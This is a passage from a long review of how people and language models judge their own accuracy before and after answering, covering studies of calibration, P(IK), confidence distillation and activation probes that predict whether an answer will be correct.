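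Each participant rated confidence on a four-point scale, from "I am guessing" to "I am very confident", at one of three moments. One group of 28 rated it before seeing the word, another 28 after seeing the word but before responding, and 30 after responding. Accuracy was similar in all the groups, between 71% and 74%. Confidence predicted accuracy in every group, but most strongly after the response. The published coefficients can be converted into accuracy for a typical participant:

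| When people rated their confidence | Accuracy when "guessing" | Accuracy when "very confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the word | 65% | 82% |
| After seeing it, before responding | 65% | 86% |
| After responding | 53% | 88% |

The gain is clearest at the bottom of the scale. People who said after responding that they were guessing performed close to chance, while those who said so before seeing the word still got about two in three right, perhaps because not having seen it made them cautious.

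The evidence for a difference between rating before the word and rating after the response is fairly strong (p = 0.003). The evidence for a difference between rating just before and just after the response is weak (p = 0.046 on a one-sided test), but this comparison is more interesting because both groups had seen the same word. Siedlecka and colleagues suggest that responding gives people extra information, such as how quickly the answer came or a sense of having made a mistake. *Implicit manifestation of prospective metacognition in betting choices enhances its efficiency* (2025) describes the same pattern across several comparisons, with later judgments tracking performance better only once the person has responded.

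Fleming, Massoni and colleagues (2016), in *Metacognition about the past and future*, used a perceptual task that required no factual knowledge. Participants saw two circles of dots for 0.7 seconds and chose the one with more dots. The researchers adjusted the difference in the number of dots for each person so that they would be right about 71% of the time, then kept it fixed for 200 trials. Participants rated their confidence after every choice. On every fifth trial they also predicted, before seeing the dots, whether they would choose correctly. The analysis included 39 people.

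Participants had a financial reason to report their confidence honestly. Someone who stated a probability p and had a true chance s of being right earned 2ps − p² points on average, which is largest when p equals s. With a true chance of 0.7, stating 0.7 earns 0.49 points on average and stating 0.9 earns 0.45. The expected loss from misstating the probability is (p − s)², the same penalty the Brier score imposes.

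Judgments made after the choice separated right from wrong choices better than predictions did, and the predictions did no better than chance. That result is only weak evidence about how well people can judge a question they have read. Every trial was equally hard and people made their predictions before seeing the dots, so they had no way to tell one trial from another. The best possible prediction was the same number every time, which, like the Flat scores earlier, can't separate right choices from wrong ones. In the anagram experiment, people had worked on each problem before judging it, and their early judgments did carry information.

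The two judgments also depended on different things. Confidence after a choice was higher when the choice was quick and correct. Predictions depended on the person's last prediction and on how confident they had felt over the previous four trials, and less on whether they had been right. In the model that fitted best, each trial moved the prediction about a quarter of the way towards the latest confidence rating. People were overconfident by similar amounts before and after choosing, and those who were more overconfident before tended to be more overconfident after (a correlation of 0.43). Seeing one's own answer therefore improved discrimination in this task without reducing overconfidence.

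Classroom studies find some reduction in overconfidence after a task. In *The Illusion of Knowing in Metacognitive Monitoring* (2018), fewer students were overconfident after a task than before it. But these studies compare judgments of a whole test or task, so they provide less evidence about how well students can identify their wrong answers.

### Delaying the judgment

Memory researchers also ask people to predict their recall while they are still learning. After studying a pair such as "ocean – tree", a person estimates the chance of later remembering "tree" when given "ocean". This estimate, called a *judgement of learning*, predicts recall poorly when made immediately after study. Nelson and Dunlosky reported in 1991 that it becomes almost perfectly accurate when made several minutes later. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz (1998) note that the delayed judgement works best when the person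 sees only the first word.

The obvious explanation is that the delay forces a recall attempt. Immediately after study, the answer to every pair, such as "tree", is still in mind, so having it in mind doesn't help predict recall next week. A few minutes later, the person has to search memory for it, and whether they find it is good evidence of whether they will recall it next time.

Spellman and Bjork (1992), in *When Predictions Create Reality*, object that the delayed judgment is itself recall practice, which improves later recall. Suppose a person recalls six of ten answers while judging, and rates those six as certain and the other four as hopeless. If recalling the six fixes them in memory, every prediction will come true on the final test, partly because judging strengthened the memories being judged. Participants did report silently recalling the answers. According to *The effect of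 delayed judgments of learning on retention* (2021), the evidence on whether delayed judgments help learning was still mixed. One possible reason is that people sometimes judge before they have fully tried to recall the answer.

The objection matters for claims about human insight, but less for finding out whether an answer can be retrieved, since trying to retrieve it is a direct test. Answering a question also doesn't change a language model's weights, so one attempt can't strengthen the model's memory for a separate attempt later.

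A second worry concerns the scoring. *Judgments of Learning at Delays* (1997) points out that immediate judgments cluster in the middle of the scale, while more than half of the delayed ones sit at its ends. The usual measure in this field, the gamma correlation, compares pairs of one remembered and one forgotten item. It is the number of pairs in which the remembered item got the higher confidence minus the number in which the forgotten item did, divided by the total of both, so tied pairs are left out. In the earlier ten-answer table, the Coarse scores had 12 pairs in the right order, 2 in the wrong order and 10 ties, so their gamma is 10/14, or 0.71. AUROC, rescaled to run from −1 to 1, is only 0.42 because it counts the ties. Two sets of judgments can therefore differ in gamma partly because people used the scale differently.

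### The names mean different things in different fields

Some papers on language models, including Kale's, use "judgement of learning" to mean confidence in an answer the model has already given. Psychologists call that *retrospective confidence* and use "judgement of learning" for a forecast, made during study, of later memory performance. *Thinking about thinking* (2018), a meta-analysis of brain-imaging studies, groups judgements of learning with feelings of knowing as prospective judgements and contrasts them with confidence in recognition. It found that the two groups involved activity in different brain regions, but it had only 14 studies of one and 17 of the other. Other research on language models keeps the psychologists' meaning. Liu and colleagues describe experiments by Huff and Ulakçı in which GPT models largely failed to predict their own later memory performance.

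The meaning of "feeling of knowing" has also shifted. Hart's participants had already failed to recall the answer when they made the judgment, while Kale's model is told not to try. A result from one field therefore can't be applied to the other just because both use the term. The studies must match in whether the judge has attempted an answer, and in whether the prediction is about recalling the answer, recognising it or having got it right.

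### Confidence in the chosen answer

Having an answer to judge also introduces new errors. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff argued in 1980 that people who have chosen an answer mostly look for reasons to support it. In their experiments, writing down a reason why the chosen answer might be wrong made people's confidence more realistic. Writing down a reason in its favour did not help, presumably because people had already thought of one.

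Having to justify an answer may also reduce overconfidence, although there is little evidence for this. In *The Role of Answer Justification in Multiple-Choice Testing* (2025), students who only picked options overestimated their scores before the test and judged them more accurately, or too low, afterwards. Students who also had to justify their answers tended to underestimate their scores both times. The study measured the gap between estimated and actual scores, so a change in the actual scores could produce the same pattern even if students were no better at judging themselves.

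Confidence can be misleading when most people make the same mistake. Koriat's 1993 paper describes a 1976 experiment in which people matched pairs of opposites in English with pairs in unrelated languages. People do better than chance at this, and in an earlier study they had been more accurate when they were more confident. For the 1976 experiment, Koriat deliberately included many pairs for which most people prefer the wrong translation. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy on the pairs that most people got right, but with lower accuracy on the pairs that most got wrong.

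Koriat's 2012 self-consistency model explains the pattern. A person weighs several considerations, and their confidence reflects how consistently these favour one answer. People in the same culture draw on much the same considerations, so if these are misleading, most people confidently choose the same wrong answer. For example, many people believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and its size and fame support that belief. On such a question, taking the answer of the more confident of two people makes a mistake more likely.

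## Asking the same model before and after it answers

Researchers can ask a language model the same question twice, with nothing carried over from the first time, to collect judgments from before and after answering on every question. Siedlecka and colleagues used separate groups of people for the two judgments. The work on language models began in 2022, and several early results concern models that are now long out of date.

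### P(True) and P(IK) in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, used four models with between 0.8 and 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Most of their tests used models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. They first checked whether the models could judge answers written by people. They took the right option and one random wrong option from each multiple-choice question, and asked the models whether each option was true or false. The largest model was well calibrated, apart from some overconfidence near the ends of the scale.

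Models had more difficulty judging their own answers with P(True). The questions covered trivia, arithmetic, the missing last word of a passage, school maths and short programs. Without worked examples, P(True) usually stayed near 50% and was poorly calibrated. Putting twenty worked examples in the prompt improved calibration but had little effect on discrimination. Models of every size were better at judging answers from smaller models than their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers lie close to its boundary between plausible and implausible, which makes them the hardest to sort.

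The model judged its answers better when it was shown more of them. For the question "Who was the third president of the United States?", the prompt listed five sampled answers as "brainstormed ideas": James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington. The model then had to judge whether James Monroe was right. The Brier score, which measures discrimination and calibration together, improved considerably on short answers and less on programs and worked maths solutions. The model can see from the list which answers it tends to repeat, so this method combines judging a given answer with checking whether the samples agree.

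For P(IK), the question-only measure, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the training data held 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the classifier learned to predict the success rate. They retrained the whole model along with the classifier. They also tried having the model write a percentage, but dropped this method after early tests showed no major gains. A high success rate doesn't always show knowledge, though. Owain Evans pointed out to them that a model asked to name a composite number up to 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random.

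The table gives the results for the largest model. The outcome here is whether more than half of the sampled answers were right.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only: AUROC | Brier score | Trained on four tasks: AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Missing last word | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
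| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| School maths (never in training) | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

A classifier trained only on trivia could still rank arithmetic questions very well, but it was poorly calibrated on new tasks, mostly because it was underconfident. On the missing-word task it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every question 0.5. Training on more tasks didn't fully solve the problem. On school maths, which was still new to the classifier, it changed from underconfident to overconfident.

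P(IK) did change sensibly with information in the prompt, even though the researchers had trained it on bare questions. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question. Shorter articles raised P(IK) more than longer ones, presumably because the answer was easier to find. For school maths problems, showing more of a correct worked solution generally raised it further. Misleading hints still raised it, though less than good ones, and hints written for a different question lowered it.

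The researchers also worried that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for any model. They compared two models of the same size, trained on different text, using trivia questions that only one of the two could answer. Each model's average P(IK) was about 0.06 higher on the questions only it got right than on those only the other got right (0.463 against 0.408 for one model, 0.477 against 0.409 for the other). P(IK) therefore depended on what the particular model knew, but only slightly.

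These experiments don't show which judgment is better. P(True) came from a prompt, while P(IK) came from a model retrained on many labelled questions, so any difference between them could be due to the timing, the training, or both.

### Giving up in advance, and approving afterwards

In *Investigating the Factual Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models with Retrieval Augmentation*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested five models, all now obsolete: text-davinci-003, ChatGPT, GPT-4, LLaMA 2 and Mistral. The questions came from Natural Questions (real search queries), TriviaQA and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts). The researchers asked each model whether it would give up before it tried to answer, and whether its answer was right afterwards.

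They published the accuracy of the later judgment but not of the earlier one, which can be worked out from their other figures. Let G be the share of questions the model gave up on, R its accuracy on the rest, and EM its accuracy on all questions. (The researchers collected an answer to every question, including those the model had given up on.) The earlier judgment is correct in two cases:

- The model goes ahead and answers correctly. This happens on a share (1 − G)R of the questions.
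- The model gives up, and its answer is indeed wrong. This share is G minus the questions it gave up on but answered correctly, or G − [EM − (1 − G)R].

The share of earlier judgments that were right is 2(1 − G)R + G − EM. For ChatGPT on Natural Questions, G is 0.574, R is 0.427 and EM is 0.334, so the earlier judgment was right about 60% of the time, compared with 43% for the later one. Ren and colleagues do not report the 60% figure, which is calculated from their results and assumes that they scored both judgments against the same answers.

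| ChatGPT (2023) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 33.4% | 69.0% | 20.8% |
| Earlier judgment correct (derived) | 60.4% | 69.6% | 71.2% |
| Later judgment correct | 43.4% | 72.0% | 43.1% |
| Best fixed reply to every question | 66.6% | 69.0% | 79.2% |

On TriviaQA, the judgments made before and after answering do almost equally well. Across all five models and three question sets, by the same calculation, the earlier judgment does better in 9 of 15 cases, 8 of them on the two harder sets.

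The last row shows why this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. On Natural Questions, a model that gave up on every question would have judged itself correctly 66.6% of the time, more often than ChatGPT did either before or after answering. When most answers are wrong, the more pessimistic judgment is right more often. ChatGPT gave up on 57% of these questions beforehand, but afterwards called 84% of its answers right.

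ChatGPT was right on 43% of the Natural Questions it chose to attempt and 26% of those it gave up on. Among its finished answers, 36% of those it called right were right, compared with 18% of those it called wrong. These figures roughly correspond to discrimination AUROCs of about 0.59 before answering and 0.55 after. Both judgments were therefore slightly informative, to a similar degree, and most of the gap in their accuracy came from how readily the model said yes.

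Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found a similar advantage for judging without answering. They gave Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o science questions in batches of ten, from high-school to PhD level. In one version the model answered all ten and estimated how many it had got right. In another it only estimated how many it could get right, and answered in a separate prompt. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, the ECE fell from 0.25 to 0.14 for Llama, from 0.39 to 0.14 for Claude and from 0.18 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. (These averages come from the individual results, because the published averages for Claude and GPT-4o are swapped.)

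The gain came from the hard questions. Claude's estimates were off by 65 points when it made them after answering PhD-level physics questions, but by only 17 when it just read the questions. On college biology, where it was usually right, its error was 8 points after answering and 17 without answering. Judging without answering made the models less confident overall, which helps a model that is overconfident and hurts one that isn't. A single estimate for ten questions also can't show whether the model can predict which ones it will miss.

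### Revising confidence after a test

People usually become somewhat less overconfident after taking a test. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on tasks including football predictions, Pictionary and factual questions. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the chatbots were largely overconfident and, unlike people, struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had done. The researchers collected the data over two years as companies updated the chatbots, and Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports that the overconfidence appeared across versions.

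In the football study, 502 people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Bard predicted the winners of American football games and estimated their own accuracy. Only Bard overestimated by much, getting 56.7% right and estimating 65.7%. The people got 60.6% right and estimated 58.7%, and ChatGPT-3.5 got 66.4% right and estimated 67.1%. The study did not test how confidence is revised, because the people and models all gave their estimates before the games were played.

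Cash and Oppenheimer argue that people and chatbots might differ because a chatbot has no equivalent of a person's sense of how easily an answer came to mind, which Koriat's participants relied on. A chatbot can still learn from its training text which kinds of question are hard. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested this explanation directly. The evidence that Gemma 3 27B evaluates its answer while writing it counts against the strongest version of the argument.

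*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that several models became more overconfident as they worked through coding and other multi-step tasks. Newer and larger models were typically no better at predicting their success in advance.

### Seven models on recall, logic and maths

The most detailed comparison of the two judgments is *Future Confidence Distillation*. Kale tested two commercial models from early 2026, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which stronger models have since replaced, and five smaller open models. The nine datasets cover factual recall (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA), logic and common sense (RiddleBench, StrategyQA and CommonsenseQA) and maths (GSM8K, SVAMP and MATH).

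The prompt for the question-only judgment told the model to think briefly about how complex the problem was, how many steps it needed and what could go wrong, then give a percentage. Kale chose the questions so that neither right nor wrong answers made up more than 65% of any set. For a model that gets nearly all school maths questions right, this leaves out many of its correct answers, so the model looks more overconfident than it would on the full set.

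In the table, each cell gives the score before and then after answering.

| Model | Recall: AUROC | Recall: ECE | Maths: AUROC | Maths: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 → 0.61 | 0.20 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 0.38 → 0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.66 → 0.70 | 0.07 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.79 | 0.19 → 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.29 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.57 | 0.34 → 0.31 |
| Qwen3 7B | 0.56 → 0.60 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.51 → 0.53 | 0.41 → 0.37 |
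| Mistral Nemo 12B | 0.60 → 0.64 | 0.47 → 0.31 | 0.62 → 0.65 | 0.27 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.32 → 0.29 | 0.63 → 0.65 | 0.32 → 0.27 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.67 → 0.71 | 0.25 → 0.22 | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.31 → 0.27 |

The later judgment is usually better. Including logic, it had the higher AUROC in 20 of 21 comparisons and the lower ECE in 19. The clear exception is Claude on logic, where the AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Claude's ECE on recall was also better for the earlier judgment, but only by 0.01. Most of the gains are about as large as the variation between repeated runs, so few of the rows are convincing alone, and the evidence comes from the consistent direction of the differences.

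Kale concludes that answering helps most in maths, but that result depends on one model, Claude. Claude's stated confidence before answering maths questions separated its right answers from its wrong ones no better than chance, and afterwards its AUROC was 0.79. Without Claude, the average AUROC gain is about 0.03 in maths and 0.05 in recall. ECE improves more consistently in maths, falling by 0.03 to 0.08 for every model, while in recall the change ranges from a slight worsening to a large improvement for Mistral.

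Attempting an answer does seem to help a model judge its factual recall, although Lu and colleagues' argument about checking facts would predict little gain. But the later judgments are still poor. After seeing its own answer to a factual question, the best of these models gave a right answer higher confidence than a wrong one about 71% of the time. Each model gave only one answer per question, so the experiment also can't show whether the later judgment separates right from wrong answers to the same question.

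### Forecasting the later judgment

Kale then trained probes at every eighth layer of the five open models to look for information the models encoded but didn't output, using 60% of the questions for training and the rest for testing.

On recall, the probes improved on stated confidence by 0.11 in AUROC before the answer and by 0.10 after it. They also cut the ECE by 0.18 before and 0.17 after. On logic, the AUROC gains were 0.09 before and 0.15 after. On maths, they were smaller, at 0.05 and 0.07, and the probe before the answer barely improved calibration. The middle layers usually gave the best calibration. A probe after the answer still beat a probe before it.

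Kale tried to get some of that advantage without waiting for the answer. The after-answer probe produced a confidence score for each training question, and a second predictor learned to reproduce those scores using only the activations from before the answer. Kale calls this *future confidence distillation*. Once trained, the second predictor needs only the question.

| AUROC, average of five open models | Probe before the answer | Distilled predictor | Probe after the answer |
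|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.696 | 0.731 | 0.756 |
| Logic | 0.628 | 0.696 | 0.722 |
| Maths | 0.634 | 0.652 | 0.668 |

By these averages, the distilled predictor closes about 58% of the gap on recall, 72% on logic and 53% on maths. Kale reports 66%, 59% and 32%, perhaps by averaging each model's recovery instead.

The distilled predictor uses exactly the same pre-answer activations as the ordinary probe, so it must be using information in them that the probe missed. One likely reason is that a score such as 0.55 or 0.95 gives more information about how close a question was than a right-or-wrong label does. A model that has not yet written an answer therefore already holds part of the information an attempt would reveal. Some of the gap remains, which is consistent with the idea that answering involves computation the model hasn't done yet.

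Kale also reports that the distilled predictor does better than an ordinary probe with as few as 25 training examples. The comparison favors the distilled predictor, which benefited indirectly from many more labelled answers because the after-answer probe that supplied its 25 scores was trained on the whole training set.

Distilled predictors also worked on new datasets of the same kind, though somewhat less accurately. They did not transfer reliably between kinds, for example from recall to maths. Calibration on new tasks was a similar problem for P(IK) in 2022.

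### Marathi questions and local knowledge

In *Beyond Calibration*, Kale collected the stated judgments again in Marathi, an Indian language, using translations of the English questions and 201 new ones about local events. Three native speakers wrote the new questions from Marathi news reports.

The English results in this paper are not an independent replication of those in *Future Confidence Distillation*. For GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, 22 of the 24 ECE and AUROC figures match after rounding, although the two papers describe different question sets. The maths questions, for example, are research-style problems in one paper and school and competition problems in the other. At least one of the descriptions must be wrong, so it's unclear which questions the two models answered.

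The two papers disagree on two figures, one of which affects the comparison. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, Claude's ECE on logic falls from 0.34 before answering to 0.27 after, but in *Beyond Calibration* it rises from 0.341 to 0.472. *Beyond Calibration* also reports that the Brier score rises from 0.316 to 0.456, which is hard to reconcile with an ECE of 0.27. If 0.472 is correct, as seems likely, Claude's judgment on logic is better before answering than after on all three measures.

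Translation changed little. The ECE moved by 0.05 or less in every case. The local questions were much harder to judge:

| Local Marathi questions | ECE before → after | AUROC before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.421 → 0.287 | 0.521 → 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.378 → 0.255 | 0.558 → 0.616 |

Before answering, both models could barely tell which local questions they would get right. They were better at judging their answers after giving them, by both measures, but still poor. Kale notes that the local and translated questions differ in more than their subject, so local knowledge may not explain the whole difference.

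The same paper examines 200 wrong answers. The model was most confident about those containing invented facts, and its average confidence in them fell only slightly, from 0.84 before answering to 0.76 after. It was least confident about answers with reasoning mistakes, both before and after. The change in confidence did not differ significantly between error types (p = 0.37).

### Advance confidence is mostly shared between models

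A question-only judgment could be accurate without self-knowledge if the model recognises which questions are hard for most models. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested this on 20 models, from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used six sets of questions covering general knowledge, law, maths and scientific programming. The models answered yes or no to prompts such as "Can you answer this without the context paragraph?"

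The models mostly ranked the factual questions on the same scale of difficulty and differed mainly in where they switched from yes to no. For one set of general-knowledge questions, this scale explained about 55% of the variation in confidence. A question's place on the scale correlated at 0.59 with how well models did on it, but only at 0.23 once Moran and Whiting left out the questions that nearly all models agreed on or that nearly all got right or wrong.

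They then compared models in pairs. If one model rates itself able to answer a question and another doesn't, the first should do better on that question if its confidence reflects its own knowledge. The average relationship was only 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1 for the general-knowledge questions, and it disappeared when the two models were about equally accurate overall.

A model's own confidence also usually predicted its success less well than the average confidence of all the models. Moran and Whiting asked a representative model the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used the share of yes replies as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.63 for GPT-4o on maths, compared with 0.74 for the average of all the models, and 0.62 for Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, compared with 0.75. The average was clearly better in six of seven comparisons and level in the other. Averaging cancels out the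 biases of individual models, so the average could predict better even if each model had some information about itself. The test on pairs is better evidence, and its result is consistent with the small difference of about 6 points that Kadavath and colleagues found between their two models.

Maths was only an apparent exception. Differences in confidence predicted which of two models would do better only in pairs where one had been trained to reason at length before answering and the other hadn't. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models often solved it first and then based their stated confidence on the result.

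A model told to judge a question without solving it may solve it anyway, which affects any test of question-only judgments. In *Future Confidence Distillation*, the five open models had at most 32 tokens for each confidence reply, which leaves little room to work out an answer. In *Beyond Calibration*, the limit for GPT-5.4 and Claude was 450 tokens, which is enough to solve many short problems.

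### What a stated number leaves out

A model's stated confidence may be uninformative even when the probabilities it gives to the possible answers are useful. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports that, on 2,487 medical exam questions, the models' median stated confidence ranged from 90 to 100 out of 100 and stayed above 80 whether or not the answer was right. The probability the models gave their chosen option was significantly more likely to be above 80% for right answers than for wrong ones. When the answer was wrong, the models often spread the probability over several options.

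A model can also fail to use information in the text it writes while judging itself. Moran and Whiting trained a simple classifier on features such as the length of the text and how often the model wrote "maybe", "because" or "wait". On three of six sets of questions, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes-or-no replies. For law questions, its AUROC was 0.79, compared with 0.47 for the model's replies. The classifier had the advantage of learning from labelled outcomes, as probes do, while the model had no feedback.

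There is still an argument for caring about the number a model states. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) compares measures based on a model's internals to experiments in which rats show confidence by waiting longer for food. It treats such measures as indirect evidence, and the model's ability to put its confidence into words as the true test. On that view, a successful probe shows that an outside observer can detect uncertainty in a model, but not that the model can report it.

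Wording also changes the confidence a model reports. Xu and colleagues found that models gave higher confidence when told to answer as an expert than as a layman, although their accuracy stayed similar. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares confidence in the same answer when the prompt presents it as the model's own and as the user's. In Kale's *Future Confidence Distillation*, only the prompt before the answer instructs the model to consider how it might fail, so a change of 0.04 in AUROC could come partly from that difference.

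## Predicting success from internal states before an answer

After a model reads a question and before it starts to answer, its activations hold some information about whether the answer will be right. Kale's distilled predictor and the 2022 P(IK) classifier both relied on this. A probe can extract this information, but it isn't clear whether the probe detects the state of the model's own knowledge or just how hard the question looks.

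### Building a probe

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, built a very simple probe for six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all since overtaken. They worked in five steps:

1. Give the model a question, after three worked examples that show the answer format. Record the activations at the last token of the question at several layers. (A layer is one stage of the model's computation, and these models have between 28 and 80.)
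2. Let the model answer at temperature zero. Label the question 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. At each layer, average the activations over all the questions labelled 1, then over all those labelled 0. The line from the "wrong" average to the "right" average is the *correctness direction*.
4. Keep the layer whose direction best separates right from wrong on questions left out of the averaging.
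5. Score new questions by how far their activations lie along that direction.

If w is the "right" average minus the "wrong" average, and m is the point halfway between the two averages, a question with activations h scores (h − m)·w / |w|. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose they had two, with a "right" average of (4, 2) and a "wrong" average of (1, −2). Then w is (3, 4), its length is 5, and m is (2.5, 0). A new question with activations (3.5, 1) scores (1 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5, or 1.4. The score is positive, so the question lies on the "right" side.

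Unlike the output of Kale's probe, this score is not a probability, so AUROC can measure it but ECE and the Brier score can't.

The early layers were of little use. Performance levelled off around the middle of each model, and the best layer ranged from the 14th of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B to the 76th of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B. The probe worked reasonably well with 160 labelled questions, and with 2,560 it did as well as with 48,540.

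### A trivia probe on other subjects

A probe that works on new trivia questions may only have learned the quirks of one question set. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues therefore trained on TriviaQA and tested on five other sets, which covered people's birth years, the countries of cities, the winners of Olympic events, simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", and school maths word problems (GSM8K).

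They compared the probe with two other question-only methods, the model's stated confidence and an "assessor". The assessor is a classifier that learns from the same record of right and wrong answers as the probe, but instead of the model's activations it uses a numerical summary of the question's text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives the average AUROC over the six models, calculated from the individual results.

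| Test questions | Probe | Assessor | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (same set as training) | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| Birth years | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Cities | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| Simple sums | 0.83 | 0.44 | 0.61 |
| Olympic medals | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| School maths problems | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

On the trivia questions, the probe did worse than a stronger assessor that used decision trees and had no access to the model's internal states. This assessor averaged 0.86 and beat the probe for all six models. On other factual subjects, the probe did better because it stayed accurate while the assessors lost most of their accuracy.

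The claim in the paper's summary that the probe outperforms stated confidence is true on average but not in every case. On simple sums, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe.

A good ranking did not provide a usable threshold. For the same model and the same sums, a classifier sorted only 52% of the questions correctly when its direction and threshold both came from trivia, compared with 94% when both came from sums. P(IK) had the same weakness on arithmetic in 2022.

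On the school maths problems, no method did much better than chance. The models got only 11–44% of these right, which suggests that they were answering without written working. The methods did poorly partly because success in trivia and success in maths lie along different directions in the models' internal states. A probe trained on the maths problems sorted about two-thirds of them correctly, compared with half for the trivia probe. Kale's predictors also failed to transfer from recall to maths.

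The other likely cause is that the outcome of a long solution depends on work the model hasn't done yet. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) tested this on competition maths problems with probes that read the model's activations before it wrote anything. The probes predicted how hard people find a problem quite well, scoring 0.83–0.87 where 1 is perfect. They predicted the model's own success rate less well, at 0.40–0.64, and this score fell steadily as GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, reasoned for longer.

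Probes can work well outside trivia when they are trained on the right kind of task. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.88 for predicting whether a model's first attempt at a program would pass its tests. Prompt length alone gave 0.66.

General-purpose detectors have been less successful. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) tested several kinds of classifier on activations from both the question and the answer. All of them performed substantially worse on new datasets, even when the questions had a similar format.

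### Reading "yes" at every layer

Chen and colleagues wanted a method that needs no labelled answers. They ask the model whether it can answer the question, then apply its final output step to the activations at every layer, for each of the last few tokens, to get the probability of "yes" at each point.

A weighted average then combines the readings into a score called *Internal Confidence*. The formula gives the last layer about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27%, and all the others together about 1%. Tokens are weighted the same way, counting back from the last one. The averaging helps because the last token of the last layer isn't always the most informative. When Llama 3.1 8B read maths problems, an earlier token and layer gave the best AUROC.

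Phi-3 mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B, all from 2024, were tested on trivia, school science questions (SciQ) and GSM8K. The average AUROC across the three datasets was 0.60 for Phi, 0.64 for Llama and 0.67 for Qwen. Reading only the last token of the last layer gave 0.60, 0.56 and 0.61 respectively.

Unlike Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, they also compared their score with eight methods that use the model's answer, though only for Qwen.

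| Qwen2.5 14B, AUROC | TriviaQA | SciQ | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal Confidence (question only) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| P(True) (sees the answer) | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Best of the eight methods that see the answer | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.69 |

Internal Confidence beat P(True) on all three sets, but the other seven answer-based methods all beat Internal Confidence on trivia and science. On GSM8K, the probability that the model gave to its whole answer did slightly better than Internal Confidence (0.685 against 0.668), although the paper describes Internal Confidence's score as the best. The paper's limitations section says that the method lags behind those that see the answer. This agrees with Kale's result that a probe after the answer beats a probe before it. Internal Confidence is attractive because it takes a fraction of a second per question.

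The method ranks questions better than it estimates probabilities. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, Llama's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.67, so a developer could not treat the score as a chance of success.

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people get wrong because of a common misconception. On this set, the plain "yes" probability had an AUROC of 0.40 for Phi and 0.43 for Llama. Both are worse than chance, meaning the models were more inclined to say they could answer the questions they then got wrong. Chen and colleagues raised the figures to 0.56 and 0.63 by centring the average on a middle layer, but they needed 100 labelled questions to find that layer, so here the method no longer works without training data.

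### Learning which questions are hard

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) object that a probe can score well without detecting anything about the model's knowledge. Activations at the end of a question also encode its topic and form. If a model is strong in science and weak in history, a probe can learn to recognise history questions and predict failure. It would then be wrong about a history question that the model can answer.

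The form of a question can also predict whether a model will answer it correctly. On the Mintaka question set, Llama 3 8B got 73% of yes-or-no questions right but only 40% of those that asked for a number. A probe can also exploit faulty answer keys. The ParaRel dataset asks what field Daniel Bernoulli worked in and accepts only "physics", although he also worked in mathematics and medicine. A probe trained on such data learns that answers to "field of work" questions are often marked wrong.

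Researchers can't list every shortcut of this kind, so Seo and colleagues estimate their combined effect:

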